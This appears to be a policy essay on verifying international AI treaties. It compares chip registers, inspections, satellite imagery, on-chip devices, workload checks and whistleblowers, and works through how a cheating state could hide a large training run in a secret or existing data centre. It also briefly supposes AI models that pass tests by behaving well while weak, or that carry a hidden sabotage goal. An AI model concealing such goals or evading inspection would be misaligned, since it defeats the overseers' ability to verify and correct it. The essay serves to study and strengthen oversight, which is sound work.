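Training the most capable models now takes far more equipment than would fit in a garage. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest in November, at about 1,037 megawatts for its computers alone. Colossus 2, which ranked first in September, had about 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

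The chips also come from very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Building a secret factory for such chips is not feasible today.

Outsiders can estimate the computing power and electricity supply of a site in China without its owner's help. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and can supply its chips with 170 megawatts. The estimate comes from satellite images, cooling equipment, company statements and what is known about Huawei's chips. Epoch AI judged one building to be in use, partly because the fans on its cooling towers were moving. About 80 per cent of Epoch's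 power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the site probably has between 120 and 240 megawatts. Company announcements cannot replace satellite images. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists, compared announcements about sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with images of those sites and found that they did not match.

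### Six ways to check

Inspectors have to confirm what known data centres are doing and make sure there are no unknown ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends several independent methods, so that a cheat who gets past one still has to get past the others.

| Method | Detects | Misses | Reveals to inspectors | Exists yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
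| Chip register | Chips missing from where they should be | Chips that were never registered | Who owns which chips, and where | Only company records and outside estimates |
| Inspections | Undeclared equipment at a site | Unknown sites, and activity between visits | The site's layout and security | Possible now, but no AI treaty provides for them |
| Satellites and power records | Large sites | Small or disguised sites | Little besides size | Yes |
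| On-chip devices | What a chip runs, and roughly where it is | Older chips and skilled tampering | Possibly everything the chip does | Basic versions only |
| Workload checks | False claims about known computers | Computers nobody has declared | Code and data, unless the analysis is sealed off | Small pilots |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Small, loyal teams | Whatever the informant knows | Yes, in other fields |

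**A chip register** would be incomplete at first. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million untraced, some of them probably smuggled. The Washington research group CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though the true figure could be between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

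Inspectors could check a complete register by looking at a small sample of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (one is the computing power of a single H100 chip). If Sudland had registered that many chips and moved 100,000 to a secret site, inspectors who asked to see 100 chips, picked at random by serial number, would have a 97 per cent chance of picking at least one that was missing. If only 10,000 were missing, they would need to ask for about 840 to have a 95 per cent chance. Sudland could claim that the missing chips had broken, so the rules would have to require it to keep broken chips.

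**Inspections** need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable now, but warns that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. That is a serious weakness because a very large data centre can finish a forbidden training run between visits. The MIRI treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would therefore keep inspectors on site and require any chips whose use they couldn't verify to stay switched off. American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

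Satellite images work well for finding data centres that draw about 10 megawatts or more, enough for 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which stand out beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all four below. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records can help, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night, and a project with its own generators may not appear in the records.

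On-chip devices could record what a chip does and sign the record so that nobody can alter it. They could also show roughly where the chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the delay before its signed reply limits how far away it can be. But the owner has years to take the chip apart. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) concludes that such devices need strong protection against tampering, possibly by states, and must not leak the owner's secrets. China would also have to trust devices inside American chips, and gaining that trust may be harder than the engineering.

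**Workload checks** test whether a data centre did the work its owner declared. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one design, to which Baker and colleagues' power meters would add the last step:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data passing between chips.
2. The owner commits to a record of the work, which it can't change afterwards.
3. Inspectors choose parts of the record at random.
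4. Computers in a sealed room, with no outside connection, repeat those parts and compare the results.
5. Power meters show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place.

Inspectors learn whether the results match without taking a copy of the model. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two pilots. Amodo is building such a system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing devices on H100 servers with a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes the failures too. Both pilots are far smaller than a commercial data centre.

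Whistleblowers can expose a project that satellites can't detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests offering asylum to informants' families and copying the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If 200 people knew about a secret project and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them would report it that year. With 20 people, the chance would be 18 per cent. These figures assume that people decide independently, which real staff don't, and a frightening enough government could make all of them much less likely to talk.

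These methods do not yet form a working system. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that nobody could verify detailed rules about data-centre computing if they came into force today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Agreements to pool resources are already verifiable, because members of a shared institution can see how it uses those resources. This is an advantage of joint projects, although seeing inside the shared institution doesn't tell members whether one of them has another project at home.

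### Hiding a run of 10^27 operations

Sudland signs a treaty that bans training runs above 10^27 operations, then secretly starts one of that size. That limit is the highest in the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, and about 250 times the size of the run that produced DeepSeek's R1. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. The table shows how long Sudland would take, with different numbers of chips, to reach 10^27 operations and to reach the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft.

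| H100s | Power for the chips | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 790 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | 42 minutes | 29 days |

Eight years is too slow to win a race, and a thousand-megawatt site would be among the largest in the world, so Sudland would probably choose about 100,000 chips. That is under 4 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's stock, and a country with that many chips could spare them.

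The site would need about 210 megawatts at Horinger's ratio of power to computing, or about 84 megawatts with the newer chips in Epoch AI's projection for Colossus 2. Sudland would also have to hide nearly $8 billion in spending, based on Horinger's estimated cost of $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Nearly all that electricity becomes heat. To carry away 100 megawatts of it by warming water by 10°C, Sudland would have to pump about 2.4 tonnes of water a second. It could put the site in a mountain and release the heat into a river, or disguise the site as a factory. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers underwater sites, where inspectors could look for heat, noise and visible equipment, but it isn't clear that anyone could build one large enough to train a leading model. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide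 100,000 chips, but that nobody could rule it out with full confidence.

Sudland may do better to hide the run inside a known data centre. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's, so 100,000 H100s would be about 9 per cent of a site the size of Colossus 2. An outside estimate that can be wrong by 40 per cent would not reveal a difference that small. Power meters and network taps inside the building could reveal it, if they were accurate and Sudland had not tampered with them. Workload checks are therefore at least as important as the search for secret bunkers.

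MIRI's limit is far harder to enforce from outside. Sudland could reach 10^24 operations in under ten months with 100 chips in a shipping container. The draft's 16-chip rule is meant to prevent this. Lower limits would keep AI weaker, but enforcing them depends much more on registers and informants.

### Better methods and smaller sites

Training runs get easier to hide every year because better methods need fewer chips. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling about threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, Sudland could match today's 100,000-chip run with about 11,000 chips in two years and 1,200 in four. By then the site's power use would have fallen from over 100 megawatts to just over one, and its cooling equipment would no longer stand out in a satellite image.

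Nobody can stop this research by watching data centres alone, because much of it takes very little computing power. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A researcher in McGinnis's garage could therefore still realistically come up with a new idea, but could no longer train the best model there. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need to test them on more chips, which are easier to detect.

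A treaty could restrict the research itself, as MIRI proposes. Scher lists 28 ways to enforce this, including interviews, undercover operations and AI programs that read a laboratory's code and report only violations. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent, though he calls the figure speculative. If he is right, satellites and inspections would stay useful for much longer. But enforcement would come close to the intrusive monitoring that Shulman and Armstrong described. It would also get harder as AI takes over the research, because a state can copy an AI researcher as often as it likes, and an AI is unlikely to report violations to a foreign government. Monitoring AI systems closely would at least raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

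Sudland could also spread its chips over many small sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models this way with little loss of efficiency. But every additional site is another one that inspectors might find. If each of 100 sites had a 1 per cent chance of being discovered, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. A single discovery might be enough to expose the programme, since inspectors could question the staff and trace the chips' serial numbers.

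The search for secret sites matters most when an agreement begins. Once inspectors have found the existing chips and can track every new one from the factory, anyone who wants to cheat has far fewer chips to hide. That is a good reason to start registering chips before anyone agrees on a treaty. Chip production is growing quickly, so the chips made before registration began would soon be a small share of the total.

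### Size and aims

If every method works, Norland's inspectors can confirm that Sudland's model took 10^25 operations to train, that Sudland used the code and data it declared, and that the model got the score it reported on a test of weapons knowledge. They still wouldn't know what the model will do when a general gives it an order. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that proving a developer followed a technical rule doesn't prove that the rule deals with the danger.

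Amodo's examples of claims that developers could one day prove have the same limit. A company might show that its chips are only running a finished model, not training a new one, that the model is one that passed certain tests, or that training follows an agreed plan. Each proof would be useful, and the second would stop Sudland from showing inspectors a gentle model and giving its army a different one. But a model can pass the tests because it behaves well while it is weak, as Shulman and Armstrong warned, or because it does exactly what its owners want, like Norland's obedient AI. Yudkowsky's Friendliness is a claim about what an AI cares about, which meters and network taps can't measure.

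How much this matters depends on the agreement. Under a treaty that bans all large training runs, states need to verify only the size of a run, whatever the model is for. Deterrence by sabotage requires them to know much more, because they must judge what a rival's project is for. A joint laboratory would give both countries the best view of a model's aims, because their engineers would choose its training together, but either government could retrain its own copy afterwards. Rules about AI in weapons are harder still to verify. Harack and colleagues expect that states could do so only to a limited extent even after five years of work, because armies won't show rivals how their weapons make decisions.

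### What nuclear inspectors can teach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts declared nuclear material, visits sites, leaves cameras running, studies satellite images and tests dust for traces of uranium and plutonium. AI inspectors could copy most of these methods, but they would have no equivalent of the dust test, because a chip keeps no trace of a past training run once its owner has wiped the memory. Unlike nuclear plants, however, computers can keep exact records of their own work, and cryptography can make those records very hard to forge.

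Nuclear history also shows the danger of inspecting only what a state declares. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was visiting its declared sites, and inspectors discovered how large it was only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The Chemical Weapons Convention tries to prevent this by letting members request short-notice "challenge inspections" of any site in another member state, which that state has no right to refuse. But as Scher notes, no member has ever requested one. A similar rule for AI might discourage cheating, or it might go unused because governments fear that rivals would demand to see their military sites in return.

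Better instruments can make new agreements possible. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told the Center for Humane Technology that networks of earthquake sensors made nuclear test ban treaties feasible because they could detect underground explosions from far away. No comparable sensor can detect AI training at small sites from a distance.

### Trials that governments could run now

Governments could test these methods before they have to rely on them. A government could set up one hidden site with 10,000 chips and another with 100,000, then ask a separate team to find them using satellites, power records and sales documents. The team would also have to report its false alarms, because a search that finds both sites but wrongly flags 300 factories would be little use in a crisis.

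To test inspections of known data centres, a team could try to divert 5 or 10 per cent of a site's computing for several months while inspectors watch the meters and taps. A treaty could rely on workload checks if the inspectors caught nearly every attempt at a site with tens of thousands of chips, but it would need a much lower limit on the size of data centres if they caught only half. The Institute for Progress has proposed a fully verifiable data centre, which would be a good place for this trial, as well as shared test equipment and prize competitions. It also wants the United States to use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

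A trial in both countries would be more convincing to the people who have to sign an agreement. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists took instruments to each other's nuclear test sites and measured the same explosions to find out whether their methods were reliable. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar trial at one commercial data centre in each country, using equipment that both sides had examined. If the two teams agreed about what the chips had done, and neither learned the other's secrets, the trial would answer the main technical objection to inspections.

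Testing whether inspectors can judge a model's aims requires a different experiment. A laboratory could train 20 models and give half of them a hidden goal, such as weakening one country's power grid when they get the chance. Testers from another country would then try to identify those ten, first with full access to the models and then with only the access a real treaty would allow. The second test is needed because no rival will accept a method that requires a copy of its best model.
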